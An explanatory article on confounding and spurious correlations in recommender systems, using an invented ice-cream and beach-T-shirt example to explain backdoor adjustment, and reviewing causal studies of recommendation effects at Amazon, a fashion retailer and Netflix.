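# Spurious correlations and confounding in recommender systems

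## Ice cream and beach T-shirts: how a season links unrelated purchases

A recommender system is software that ranks items for a user by a predicted response, such as a click, a purchase or a rating. Online shops, streaming services and social networks rely on these systems because their catalogues hold far more than any customer could look through. Most learn from a log of which items the service showed to which users and how those users responded. A common approach, collaborative filtering, assumes that people who responded similarly in the past will do so again, so one customer's purchases help predict what a similar customer will want.

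A log records behaviour under the conditions of its time. Some of its regularities come from people's tastes, and others come from a context, an outside condition such as a season, a holiday or a sale that pushed two kinds of behaviour up or down together. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. The association it leaves in the log is a spurious correlation, which does not reflect an effect of one behaviour on the other and can vanish when conditions change. *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter in a textbook on causal inference (Pearl, Glymour and Jewell, 2016), gives the standard example of ice-cream sales and violent crime, which rise together because hot weather increases both.

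*Towards Out-of-Distribution Sequential Event Prediction* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an online shop where people buy both ice cream and beach T-shirts in summer. A recommender trained on summer purchases learns to treat buying ice cream as a sign that the shopper wants a T-shirt, and it keeps recommending T-shirts to ice-cream buyers in winter. Someone who buys ice cream in winter most probably loves desserts, so another dessert would be a better recommendation. The paper gives no figures for this example, so the ones below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

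### Training and testing on a log

A recommender model takes a user's history and returns a score for each item. The scores depend on adjustable numbers called parameters, and ordinary training looks for the values that minimise the model's average error on the logged data. The usual error measure is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the user did next. The values that minimise average cross-entropy also make the logged data most probable, which is why textbooks call ordinary training both empirical risk minimisation and maximum likelihood. It is still the standard method in industry. *STARS* (Chen, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes a recommender from the delivery company Gopuff that reads up to 200 past events per user and learns by cross-entropy to pick out the next item from a set of alternatives.

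Researchers then test the model on interactions they kept out of training. Three measures are common in this literature. The hit ratio at ten (HR@10) is the share of test cases in which the model ranks the item the user chose among its top ten. Normalised discounted cumulative gain at ten (NDCG@10) also takes into account the item's position in the top ten, giving full credit for first place and less for each place below it. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a randomly picked interaction that took place above a randomly picked one that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

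A model trained in the ordinary way can be expected to have low error on new data only if those data resemble its training data. *ELBO_TDS* (2025) points out that recommenders implicitly make this assumption, and that flash sales, marketing campaigns and seasons repeatedly violate it. Such a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift. Confounding and distribution shift often occur together, and the literature tends to conflate them, but we can use the shop's numbers to distinguish them.

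### A log with two seasons

Suppose the log holds 1,000 summer shoppers and 1,000 winter shoppers. In summer, 60% buy ice cream and 30% buy a beach T-shirt. In winter, 10% buy ice cream and 2% buy a T-shirt. Within each season the two purchases are independent, so ice-cream buyers buy a T-shirt exactly as often as everyone else.

| | Ice-cream buyers | T-shirts among them | Other shoppers | T-shirts among them |
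|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 600 | 180 (30%) | 400 | 120 (30%) |
| Winter | 100 | 2 (2%) | 900 | 18 (2%) |
| Whole log | 700 | 182 (26%) | 1,300 | 138 (10.6%) |

The rows for individual seasons show no link between ice cream and T-shirts, but in the bottom row, ice-cream buyers take the T-shirt about two and a half times as often as other shoppers. The link appears because ice-cream buyers were more likely to shop in summer, and T-shirts sell better in warm weather. Of the 700 ice-cream buyers, 600 (86%) came in summer, compared with 400 of the 1,300 other shoppers (31%).

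Ordinary training will learn this link and keep it. A model whose only input is whether the shopper bought ice cream assigns some T-shirt probability p to those who did. The log-likelihood of the 700 records is 182 log p + 518 log(1 − p). It is highest where its derivative, 182/p − 518/(1 − p), equals zero, at p = 182/700, or 26%. Adding more shoppers in the same proportions would make the 26% estimate more precise but would not remove the link.

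The 26% figure is the correct chance that an ice-cream buyer picked at random from these 2,000 shoppers also bought a T-shirt, if we don't know the date. But it is misleading when a shop uses it to make recommendations in a particular month. In January, for example, the T-shirt rate among ice-cream buyers is 2%.

The usual tests can miss this confounding. On a random held-out sample of the whole log, using ice-cream purchases to separate T-shirt buyers from other shoppers gives an AUC of 0.63, clearly better than the 0.50 expected from guessing. Among summer shoppers alone, or winter shoppers alone, the AUC is 0.50. The model is only separating summer records from winter ones, which doesn't help predict who will buy a T-shirt on any given day, because all of that day's shoppers are in the same season.

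### The graph, the backdoor path and the do-operator

A causal graph draws each variable as a point and each direct influence as an arrow. For the T-shirt the graph is small:

```
            Season (C)
            /        \
           v          v
  Ice cream (S)     T-shirt (Y)
```

The letters follow Yang and colleagues, where S is the sequence of past purchases, Y is the next purchase and C is the context. Their general graph also has an arrow from S to Y, since past purchases may well affect the next one. The T-shirt example has no such arrow, and S and Y are connected only through the season.

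The route from ice cream back to the season and then to the T-shirt is a backdoor path, meaning a path between two variables that begins with an arrow pointing into the supposed cause. Such a path carries association but no effect of one variable on the other. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) attributes the whole difference between a causal effect and an ordinary conditional probability to associations through backdoor paths. Holding the right variables fixed "blocks" the path. Pearl and Bareinboim's *External Validity* (2014) defines a set of variables as blocking a path if it contains a variable on the path that sends out an arrow along it, as the season does here. A path on which two arrows collide at a variable is blocked from the start, but it opens if the analyst holds fixed that variable or something further downstream of it. Looking only at summer shoppers,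 or only at winter shoppers, holds the season fixed and blocks the path, which is why the single-season rows of the table show no link.

Conditioning means comparing shoppers who happened to buy ice cream with those who did not. Intervening means making people have ice cream, and it can give a quite different answer. P(Y|S) is the probability that a shopper who chose to buy ice cream also buys a T-shirt, while P(Y|do(S)) is the probability that a shopper would buy one if somebody imposed the ice cream. Pearl and Bareinboim's do-operator, do(x), replaces the mechanism that normally determines x with a constant and leaves every other mechanism in the model unchanged. On the graph, this erases the arrow from season to ice cream.

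The shop could intervene by giving a free tub of ice cream to a random half of its customers in each season. Of the 500 summer customers who got a tub, 150 would buy a T-shirt, and of the 500 winter ones, 10 would, for a total of 160 in 1,000, or 16%. The rate would also be 16% among customers who didn't get a free tub, because getting one would no longer depend on the weather.

### Backdoor adjustment

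A shop can get the 16% without giving anything away, provided that it recorded the season. Backdoor adjustment takes the prediction made within each value of the confounder and averages these predictions, weighting each by how common that value is in the whole population:

P(Y|do(S)) = Σ P(Y|S, C = c) · P(C = c), summed over the seasons c.

Yang and colleagues derive the formula in three steps. First, by the law of total probability, the chance that a shopper buys a T-shirt when ice cream is imposed is the average of that chance across the seasons, weighted by how probable each season is once ice cream has been imposed. Second, imposing ice cream does not change the season, so the weights are the seasons' ordinary frequencies. Third, no backdoor path remains open within a single season, so shoppers who chose ice cream can stand in for shoppers who had it imposed on them.

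With the shop's figures, the season-adjusted rate for ice-cream buyers is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2% = 16%. Other shoppers have the same rates within each season, so their adjusted rate is also 16%, and the false link disappears.

Ordinary training estimates the pooled rate, which, like the adjusted rate, is an average of the two seasonal rates. For ice-cream buyers, the weights are P(C|S), the seasons' shares within that group: 0.857 × 30% + 0.143 × 2% = 26%. For other shoppers, the weights are 0.308 and 0.692, which give 10.6%. Adjustment changes only the weights, using the same set for both groups.

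The T-shirt example is extreme because the whole association is spurious. When there is a true effect, adjusting for the confounder reveals it, sometimes with the opposite sign to the unadjusted association. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell give the example of a drug whose pooled records suggest that it harms patients. Yet men recover more often with it (93% against 87%), and so do women (73% against 69%). Women recover less often in general and took the drug more often, which lowers the pooled recovery rate for drug-takers. Weighting the rates for men and women by their shares of the 700 patients gives recovery rates of 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without it, a benefit of five percentage points.

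A shop cannot tell from its data alone which variables to adjust for. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell require a set of variables that blocks every backdoor path and contains nothing that the supposed cause affects. In their counterexample, a drug changes blood pressure, which is measured at the end of the study. Adjusting for blood pressure would then remove part of the drug's effect. A shop that adjusted for visits to its beachwear page *after* the ice-cream purchase could make the same error, and could not detect it from its log. The season is a safe choice because we already know that buying ice cream does not affect it.

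### A cake, and the price of adjustment

Suppose the shop also sells a cake that 20% of ice-cream buyers want, in summer and winter alike, and recommends either the T-shirt or the cake to each ice-cream buyer. The table compares three models. The pooled model is trained in the ordinary way on the whole log, without the season. The adjusted model uses the backdoor formula. The season-aware model takes the current season as an input and uses only that season's rates. The last column assumes that recommended items sell at the rates in the log.

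| Model | Predicted T-shirt / cake | Offer in summer | Offer in winter | Sales to the log's 700 ice-cream buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 26% / 20% | T-shirt (30% buy) | T-shirt (2% buy) | 182 |
| Adjusted | 16% / 20% | Cake (20% buy) | Cake (20% buy) | 140 |
| Season-aware | summer 30% / 20%, winter 2% / 20% | T-shirt (30% buy) | Cake (20% buy) | 200 |

As in the original story, the pooled model makes the wrong recommendation in winter. But the adjusted model makes the wrong one in summer, when it recommends cake, which 20% of shoppers buy, instead of the T-shirt, which 30% would have bought. Over the whole log, the adjusted model sells 140 items and the pooled model sells 182, because most ice-cream buyers shop in summer, when the pooled model recommends the better item. A researcher who tested both models on a random sample of the same log would correctly conclude that the causal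 correction reduced sales for that mix of shoppers.

Whether adjustment helps therefore depends on when future ice-cream buyers shop. If a share q of them shop in summer, the T-shirt sells at 2% + 28% × q, which beats the cake when q exceeds about 64%. In the log, 86% of ice-cream buyers shopped in summer, but the adjusted model uses 50%, the summer share of all shoppers. This weighting makes sense for a shop that must choose one fixed offer without knowing which season it will run in, and wants it to do tolerably in both. It makes little sense for a shop that knows the season, because the adjusted T-shirt rate of 16% is not the actual rate in either one.

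Such a shop should condition on the season, using P(Y|S, C = today's season) instead of averaging over seasons. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell make the general point that if a covariate alone blocks the backdoor paths, the observed rates at one value of it already give the effect at that value, with no summation. The season-aware model can also be read as backdoor adjustment with all the weight on the present season. Both conditioning and ordinary adjustment stop ice cream purchases from acting as a proxy for the weather, but ordinary adjustment also discards what the shop knows about the weather, which helps predict T-shirt sales.

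Yang and colleagues describe the relation between past and next purchases that remains after adjustment as causal, and as one that does not change with the environment. Calling it causal is generous in the case of the dessert lover who buys both ice cream and cake, since a free tub of ice cream would hardly make anybody want cake. A liking for desserts leads to both purchases, so it is itself a common cause, and adjusting for the season does not remove its influence. This is useful for a recommender, because the shopper who likes desserts in July will still like them in January, when the weather has changed. But it suggests that a recommender needs relations that stay stable under the changes it will meet, and that a causal effect in the strict sense is only one way to get that stability.

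Although conditioning is better, people still use adjustment, partly because a shop can only condition on what it recorded. Yang and colleagues stress that the contexts behind behaviour usually go unrecorded or even undefined, and their method, CaseQ, infers them from the purchases. Conditioning also needs past examples of the present context. A model trained on a log with only one winter cannot separate what is typical of winters from what was peculiar to that one, and if the log has no winter at all, the model has no winter purchases to learn from.

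When the context is a date, though, it is easy to supply, and Gopuff's recommender, STARS, does so. It learns a vector for the time of year, combines it with signals such as holidays, promotions and local weather, and adds the result to the user's or the items' representation at serving time, without retraining the main model. The measured benefit is modest: when Chen and colleagues removed the calendar, event and promotion signals, Recall@5, the share of wanted items that reach the top five, fell from 0.1653 to 0.1620, about 2%. Recall@50 fell by about 5%, and Recall@1 did not fall. They add that the signals matter more in seasonal or promotion-heavy periods, which is plausible, but an average over all periods cannot show it. In the toy shop, the season-aware model produces only a tenth more sales than the pooled one over the whole log (200 against 182) but ten times as many to winter's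 ice-cream buyers (20 against 2), so a small average gain is compatible with a large gain in some weeks. The average gain could also be small because a history of 200 events already indicates the season.

The live test of STARS doesn't settle the matter either. It was an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions of a system, but it compared all of STARS with all of an older recommender. The paper also calls the result statistically significant in one place and not yet significant in another.

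### How the link enters embeddings and attention weights

The model in the example has one input and stores the false link as one number, the 26%. A modern recommender represents each item by an embedding, a list of several hundred learned values. The link is spread across these lists, so there is no single number to inspect.

The model learns this link through its loss function. STARS, like many recommenders, condenses the user's history into a vector h and gives every candidate item k an embedding e_k. It scores each item by the dot product of h and e_k (the sum of the products of their entries), plus a fixed correction for popularity. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities p_k that add up to one. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss shows how each training step changes the embeddings. The embedding of the item the user took next moves towards h in proportion to 1 − p_k, and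 every other candidate's embedding moves away from h in proportion to its own p_k. So each time a T-shirt follows an ice cream, the T-shirt's embedding shifts towards the vector that represents ice-cream buyers, and each time something else follows, it shifts back a little. For records that share the same h, these shifts cancel out when the model's probability for the T-shirt equals the pooled frequency, which is the share of those records in which the T-shirt came next.

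The ice cream's embedding also moves, since h is a function of it, and the two items end up in positions where one raises the other's score. The rule doesn't account for the season, so a T-shirt bought in July and a cake bought in January affect the embeddings in the same way. Because July has six times as many ice-cream buyers, its purchases mostly determine the final embeddings. STARS partly guards against this by building each item embedding from a frozen vector, computed from the product's text, and a small offset learned from the log. Product descriptions give little reason to place ice cream near beachwear, but the offset and the rest of the network can still learn to link them.

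The model can also learn the link through attention. In a transformer, the type of network behind STARS and many of its rivals, attention decides how much each past item contributes to the user vector. The network computes a query, a key and a value from the embedding at each position in the history. It takes the dot products of the current position's query with the past items' keys, applies a softmax to get weights a_i that add up to one, and outputs the weighted sum z of the values v_i. A small rise in item i's score changes the output by an amount proportional to a_i(v_i − z). Training therefore raises an item's weight when moving z toward v_i improves the prediction. If a history contains both batteries and ice cream, the weight on the ice cream goes up, because across the whole log ice cream helps to predict the T-shirt and batteries do not, and the network applies the same learned weighting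 in January.

Hou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CausalRec*, start from this weakness. Their example is a phone cable and a phone case, which appear in the same histories because people who buy a phone buy both. They also note that if items influence one another linearly, the covariances between them result from a mixing matrix applied to independent noise. The covariances of an attention layer's outputs have the same form, with the attention weights as the mixing matrix. From this they argue that attention can recover the causal graph, and they add constraints so that only one graph can fit.

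The likeness is real, but a season can also create covariance between purchases that don't influence each other. In the toy log, the covariance of the two purchases is 0.091 − 0.35 × 0.16 = 0.035 (the share of shoppers who buy both, less the product of the separate shares). All of it comes from the difference between the seasons, since the covariance within each season is zero. Hou and colleagues also assume that the noise terms of different items are independent. That assumption can hold when the common cause is a phone purchase, which is itself an item in the history, but it fails when the cause is an unrecorded summer, because the heat affects the noise terms of both ice cream and T-shirts. Their method therefore addresses common causes inside the log but has no guarantee against those outside it. Its reported benefit is also a little uncertain, because the average gain in hit ratio is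 7.21% in the abstract and 4.71% in the introduction.

### A log from a single season

If we delete the winter rows and train on the 1,000 summer shoppers alone, the model has no false link to learn. Of the 600 ice-cream buyers, 180 buy a T-shirt, and of the 400 others, 120 do, which is 30% in both groups. The season is the same in every remaining row, so it cannot make the two purchases vary together.

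The model still fails in winter. It predicts a T-shirt rate of 30% when the true rate is 2%, and it still ranks the T-shirt above the cake. An ice-cream buyer in January sees beachwear, as before, but the cause is distribution shift. The model also predicts 30% for a winter shopper who bought no ice cream, so the error is in the overall T-shirt rate, not in the link between ice cream and T-shirts. Backdoor adjustment cannot correct this because the data cover only one season, and averaging over one season gives that season's rate. The correction requires winter data or outside knowledge that beachwear sells badly in the cold.

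Confounding can also occur without a shift. A shop with equally many customers in the northern and southern hemispheres, for example, has half of them in summer on every day of the year. Its log has the same false link as the two-season log, but the mix never changes, so the pooled 26% stays correct on average. The shop makes fewer sales by ignoring where each customer lives (182 against 200, in the figures above), but it avoids the drop from 26% to 2%, which requires both a confounded log and a later change of season.

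Yang and colleagues do not fully separate confounding from distribution shift. Their setup gives each training example its own context, which allows the log to mix seasons. But when they explain why maximum likelihood fails, they write the training data as draws under one context. Read literally, that is the single-season log, where the season cannot confound anything and the shift alone does the damage. Their example of summer correlating ice cream with T-shirts needs the mixed log, or at least a summer with some cool weeks. Real logs usually span several contexts, so the inconsistency does little harm to the method. It does matter for diagnosis, because a recommender's failure in a new season is not enough to show that it learned a spurious correlation. Finding out requires comparing rates within each context, as the table does.

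### What frequent retraining can repair

The obvious remedy is to retrain often on recent data, which works very well in midwinter. Over the past 30 days, the T-shirt rate is 2% among both ice-cream buyers and everyone else, so a model trained only on that period learns neither the false link nor the wrong T-shirt rate. It recommends the cake, as the season-aware model does, without using the date as an input.

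Retraining works less well when the season changes. Suppose summer becomes winter overnight, with equally many shoppers each day. Fifteen days later, the window holds half summer and half winter, like the two-season log, and the freshly retrained model predicts that 26% of ice-cream buyers will buy the T-shirt. Besides lagging behind the change, retraining has temporarily introduced a strong false link that is absent from either season's data alone. The summer data also keeps a large influence on the prediction, because a summer day contributes six times as many ice-cream buyers as a winter day. The T-shirt's predicted rate falls below the cake's 20% only once 24 of the 30 days are winter days, so the shop recommends beachwear to ice-cream buyers for more than three weeks of winter despite retraining every night.

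A shorter window reduces the delay but leaves less data. With 250 winter shoppers a week, a one-week window holds about 25 ice-cream buyers, whose expected purchases total five cakes and 0.5 T-shirts. In a catalogue of thousands of items, most pairs would never occur together in that window. The short window also discards last summer's data, so the model has to learn about T-shirts again every June, whereas a model with the season as an input could apply what it learned in earlier summers.

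Retraining doesn't help when the context varies within the training window. If hot and cool days alternate within a week, and ice cream and T-shirts both sell on the hot ones, the week's log contains the false link and the model learns it again at every retraining. Promotions on shopping platforms can last only a few hours, so they may end before the next retraining begins. Refreshing user vectors does less than retraining. Gopuff's system recomputes its user vectors every day from the latest interactions, but it uses the model it has already trained. The refresh adds yesterday's ice cream to the shopper's history without changing which products the model associates with ice cream.

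## Winter gloves and hats on Amazon: finding correlated demand in browsing logs

Seasonal demand can make a recommender look more effective than it is. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) describes shoppers who visit Amazon for winter gloves and click on a winter hat recommended on the gloves' page. If we simply count clicks, we credit the recommender with these visits to the hat's page. But people shopping for gloves probably want other winter clothing too, and might have searched for a hat without the recommendation.

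Sharma and his co-authors call this problem correlated demand, meaning that interest in a product rises and falls with interest in the products recommended beside it. Cold weather is the confounder here, as summer was for ice cream and T-shirts. The problem is probably common, because Amazon's "Customers who bought this also bought" list selects products that the same people buy. Earlier studies simply counted clicks and credited recommenders with roughly 10–30% of site activity and revenue.

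The study estimates how many product views would disappear without the recommendations. It does not test whether a model's predictions fail in a new season, which was the problem in the T-shirt example. A recommender could predict hat clicks accurately all year and still cause very few hat views.

### What the logs contain

The data came from Internet Explorer users who had installed the Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their browsing history. Amazon's web addresses included a code for the type of link a visitor had followed, so the researchers could separate clicks on recommendations from direct visits, which came through search or ordinary browsing. After removing likely bots and sellers, they had 23.4 million visits by 2.1 million users to 1.38 million products, from September 2013 to May 2014. They could not reliably identify purchases, which took place on encrypted pages, so all their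 results concern page views.

About 30% of product views came through recommendations. The share was just under 30% for books and over half for shoes and clothing. During the winter holidays, total visits rose while the share from recommendations fell to about 25%. Sharma and colleagues suggest that holiday shoppers are looking for specific gifts and are less interested in browsing. That is plausible, but because the share varies so much between categories, a change in the mix of products viewed could also have lowered it. The dip is therefore poor evidence that the recommendations got worse in December.

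### Causal and convenience clicks

A convenience click takes a shopper to a product that he or she would have found anyway. A causal click leads to a view that would not have happened without the recommendation. For a page with v visits, of which v′ come from people who might have gone on to the recommended product regardless, the number of recommendation clicks is

r = ρ(v − v′) + σv′.

The first term counts causal clicks and the second counts convenience clicks. The researchers want to know ρ, the causal click rate; σ is the rate at which the v′ visits turn into convenience clicks. A log records v and r but not v′, so the researchers cannot use it to separate the two terms on an ordinary day.

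An invented example shows how a sudden surge of visits can help. Suppose half of the glove shoppers who already want a hat click on the link, and 2.5% of the others do.

| | Ordinary day | Gloves appear on television | Cold snap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the gloves | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Visitors who want a hat anyway | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Convenience clicks | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Causal clicks | 2 | 12 | 10 |
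| All clicks on the hat link | 12 | 22 | 60 |
| Direct visits to the hat | 25 | 25 | 125 |

On an ordinary day, 12% of visits to the gloves' page include a click on the hat. When the gloves appear on television, visits rise by 400 and clicks by 10. Dividing the change in clicks by the change in visits gives the causal click rate, 10/400, or 2.5%. The ten convenience clicks happen on both days, so they cancel out when we subtract one day from the other.

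The same calculation fails in the cold snap because the weather brought in more people who wanted hats anyway. Clicks rise by 48 and visits by 400, which again gives 12%. The last row distinguishes the two surges in the log, since direct visits to the hat stay at 25 in the television case but rise fivefold in the cold snap.

Economists call an event like the television appearance a natural experiment, because it changes one thing almost as if a researcher had assigned the change at random. They would call the surge an instrumental variable, something that shifts the supposed cause (seeing the gloves page) and affects the outcome (a click on the hat) only through that cause. Earlier studies had used well-known events, such as a book's appearance on Oprah Winfrey's show. But publicity can also raise interest in the recommended products. When the writer George Saunders went on *The Colbert Report*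 in January 2013 to promote *Tenth of December*, some viewers probably also became curious about his older books, which Amazon recommended on the new book's page. The method therefore needs both a surge in traffic to the first product and steady direct traffic to the recommended one.

### Finding 4,774 surges

Instead of thinking of suitable events in advance, Sharma and colleagues searched the logs for them. A day counted as a surge if it met four conditions:

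- visits were at least five times the product's median daily traffic over the nine months;
- visits were also at least five times those of the previous day, and five times the average of the previous week;
- at least ten different users visited;
- the product had some visits on at least five of the seven days before the surge and five of the seven days after it.

This produced 4,774 surges on 4,126 products. Most had fewer than 100 visits from toolbar users, and the largest had 628. Many led to no recommendation clicks.

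The next filter limited how much a recommended product's direct traffic could vary. Over the week up to the surge, its highest and lowest daily values could differ by at most (1 − β) times the jump in visits to the surging product. At β = 1 direct traffic has to be constant, and at β = 0 it can vary by as much as the surge itself. The researchers chose β = 0.7, which kept 4,314 surges, about 90%. Above that value the number of surges fell quickly, and the remaining products had so little traffic that their click rates were hard to estimate.

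A threshold of 0.7 is less strict than it sounds because it is measured against the size of the surge. In the invented cold snap, visits to the gloves rise by 400, so direct visits to the hat may vary by up to 120. They vary by only 100, so the filter accepts the cold snap, even though it should remove events of this kind. The researchers inspected surges by hand and report that the accepted ones typically looked right, with hundreds of extra visits to one product and a handful to the other. Any cold snaps the filter did accept would make the causal click rate look too high.

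### At most a quarter

The estimated causal click rate was roughly 4% with no real restriction on direct traffic (β = 0) and closer to 3% at the chosen threshold. Simple counting gave more than 15% for e-books and toys.

To estimate what share of clicks the recommender had caused, the researchers multiplied visits in the week before each surge by the causal click rate, then divided the result by the actual number of clicks that week. The answer was about 25%. This is an upper bound because the calculation applies the causal rate to every visitor, including those who wanted the second product anyway. In the invented shop, it would give 2.5 causal clicks out of 12 on an ordinary day, or 21%, when the true figure is 2 out of 12, or 17%.

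If recommendation clicks make up about 30% of all views and a quarter of them are causal, the recommender causes roughly 8% of Amazon's traffic. Sharma and his co-authors note that this is close to the result of a 2012 experiment by Belluf, Xavier and Giglio. In that experiment, which had 600,000 participants, recommendations raised page views per user by 5–9% on a Latin American shopping site. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because the 25% comes from one type of recommendation on surging products, and the 8% figure depends on applying it to every type of recommendation on the site.

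### Whom the estimate covers

The method measures how visitors respond when a surge brings them to a page. Economists call this a local average treatment effect, and it can differ from the average over all visitors. I think that possible difference is the most serious threat to the claim of "at most a quarter".

If people who saw a book on television look only at that book's page and then leave, they may click on fewer recommendations than regular shoppers would, regardless of what else the regular shoppers planned to look at. The estimated causal rate would then be too low for ordinary days, and a quarter would no longer be an upper bound.

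The researchers could check this only indirectly. They measured each visitor's interest in the product's category by the share of the visitor's page views that went to it. Highly interested visitors made up a larger share of traffic during surges than at normal times, which is evidence against the idea that surge visitors were browsing idly. The evidence isn't conclusive, because someone with a strong interest in a category may also know exactly which product to buy.

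Surging products were also more popular than average, and they included a disproportionate number of e-books and relatively few DVDs. Some might have surged because their price was cut, which would make the recommended products look expensive and reduce clicks on them. Deal websites supplied about 3% of visits to surging e-books, but excluding those visits changed the results little, and a manual check of 30 products found no noticeable price changes on the day of the surge. Surges were also concentrated in the holiday period, but excluding those between 15 November and 31 December made no significant difference, so Christmas shopping alone does not explain the low causal rate.

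Direct traffic can also stay flat when demand rises, because a convenience click replaces a search. Suppose the television programme had brought in 80 more people who wanted a hat, and all of them saw the link before they searched. Convenience clicks would rise by 40 while direct visits to the hat stayed at 25. Demand would look steady in the log, so the method would count the extra clicks as causal. This error also inflates the estimated causal rate, so the estimate remains an upper bound.

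### The split-door criterion

In *Split-door criterion*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2016) turn this weakness into an explicit assumption and drop the need for surges. They split visits to the hat into two "doors", recommendation clicks and direct visits, and look for periods when direct visits to the hat vary independently of visits to the gloves. They assume that any hidden demand affecting both glove visits and hat clicks also affects direct visits to the hat, which they call connectedness.

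In a linear model, for example, hidden demand u changes visits to the gloves by γ₁u and direct visits to the hat by γ₃u, with unrelated noise added to each. The covariance of the two kinds of visit is then γ₁γ₃Var(u). Connectedness guarantees that γ₃ is not zero, so if the covariance is zero, either demand has no effect on glove visits (γ₁ = 0) or demand did not vary. In both cases the backdoor path from glove visits to hat clicks is closed. The method also assumes that separate influences do not cancel out exactly. Exact cancellation is unlikely when the same weather raises demand for both products.

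The researchers applied the test to the same Amazon logs in 15-day windows. Of 114,469 candidate product pairs, more than 7,000 passed at their preferred strict level. The causal click rate was 2.6% (error range 2.0–2.7%), compared with 9.6% from simple counting. They estimate that 50–80% of recommendation traffic, depending on the product category, would have happened without the recommendations. Over 20,000 pairs passed a looser test, but about one in five of those was probably invalid.

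The close match with the earlier 3% is weaker support than it seems, partly because both figures come from the same logs and partly because the two methods treat convenience clicks differently. The surge method uses the change in clicks, which removes a constant stream of convenience clicks. The split-door estimate divides all the clicks in a window by all the visits, so it includes them. At the invented shop, a window of 14 ordinary days and the day of the television appearance would have 190 clicks and 1,900 visits. The estimate would be 10%, four times the causal rate, even though demand for hats is steady throughout. Another feature of the split-door method may lower its estimate. It adds up click rates only for the recommendations that pass the test, so if the 9.6% covers every recommendation on a page, part of the gap between that figure and the split-door estimate comes from counting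 fewer links.

### Switching the links off

A randomised experiment avoids most of these difficulties. For *Measuring the Value of Recommendation Links on Product Demand*, Kumar and Hosanagar (2018) worked with a US fashion retailer that removed recommendations from its product pages for some visitors between April and June 2015. The experiment covered 434,353 sessions without recommendations and 435,411 with up to four similar products recommended on each page. Visitors who saw no recommendations could still find those products through search and category pages.

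After viewing a product, visitors viewed the products recommended for it 0.267 times on average when the page displayed those recommendations, and 0.176 times when it did not. About two thirds of these views would therefore have happened without the recommendations, which looks close to the three quarters on Amazon.

The two figures count different things, however, because the 0.267 includes views by people who saw the links but reached the second product by searching. The links added 0.091 views. If these came through clicks, they make up at least 34% of all clicks on recommendations, and more if some of the 0.267 came through search. The fashion experiment therefore puts the causal share at a third or more, compared with a quarter or less in the Amazon study. Both could be right, since the sites and the types of recommendation differ, but the experiment doesn't support applying Amazon's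 upper limit to other shops.

Counting per page view also slightly understates the links' effect, because the links led people to view more pages. Measured per session, which is closer to what the retailer randomised, about 58% of recommended-product views would have happened anyway.

The effect on the whole site was closer to the earlier estimates. Kumar and Hosanagar report a 7.5% rise in daily page views per product, from a regression on logarithms, while the raw average number of product pages viewed per session rose about 12%, from 2.77 to 3.10. They also report an 11% rise in the combined sales of a product and its recommended alternatives, but that measure can count the same purchase twice, once for the item itself and once as a recommendation on another item's page. Sales counted only under the item's own page rose about 5%, which is probably a better guide to what the retailer gained.

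Another field experiment, with 555,800 customers of a large shopping platform, supports the idea that people search when recommendations don't help them. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* reports that the platform made its home page recommendations less relevant for some customers, and those customers searched significantly more.

Netflix has published the most recent measurements, though they compare recommenders with one another, not with having no recommendations. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of viewing choices to data from about two million US users. They compared how likely users are to watch a title Netflix recommends to them with how likely an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. Of the difference, 51.3% arose because Netflix recommends titles to people who were already more likely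 to watch them, which is the streaming equivalent of correlated demand. Another 6.8% was the effect a recommendation would have on anyone, and the remaining 41.9% came from choosing users who respond especially strongly to the recommendation.

By this account, recommendations cause nearly half of the difference, a much larger share than on Amazon. The model estimates that random recommendations would reduce engagement, the chance that a user watches anything on a given day, by 16%. These figures depend on the assumption that, once the model accounts for what Netflix knew about a user, the remaining variation in recommendations is as good as random. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of a randomised experiment that made some categories of title more prominent. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*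 (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes another Netflix experiment, with 8.5 million users, in which better recommendations increased total viewing. At least some of the viewing that follows a recommendation is therefore additional.

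## Films and restaurants: inferring a context that was never recorded

The Amazon study could detect hidden demand for hats because the log also recorded direct visits to the hat's page. Most logs have no such second record. A film-rating site stores a list of films for each user and a restaurant-review site stores a list of restaurants, but neither records which holiday, festival or publicity campaign was going on at the time. Yang and colleagues, who gave the ice-cream example, designed CaseQ for logs like these. It assumes that a hidden context C influences both a user's past events S and the next event Y, and it trains a network to infer C from S. Their main tests used film ratings from MovieLens, a recommendation site run by the research group GroupLens, and business reviews from Yelp.

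### From the adjustment formula to a training objective

The adjustment formula, P(Y|do(S)) = Σ P(Y|S, c) P(c), requires a prediction for each context and that context's frequency. A shop that recorded the season can estimate both from its log. If the context was not recorded, the shop cannot sort its records by context or count how often each one occurs.

CaseQ therefore adds a guess, Q(C|S), which gives each possible context a probability based on the user's history. Multiplying and dividing by Q leaves the sum unchanged but turns it into an average over the guessed contexts:

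log P(Y|do(S)) = log Σ Q(c|S) · [P(Y|S, c) P(c) / Q(c|S)]

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. Moving the logarithm inside the sum gives a lower bound:

log P(Y|do(S)) ≥ Σ Q(c|S) log P(Y|S, c) − KL(Q(C|S) ‖ P(C))

The first term on the right rewards accurate predictions in the contexts to which the network assigns high probability. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the guess matches the contexts' general frequencies and grows as they differ more. Yang and colleagues train the network to raise this bound, a procedure they call variational context adjustment.

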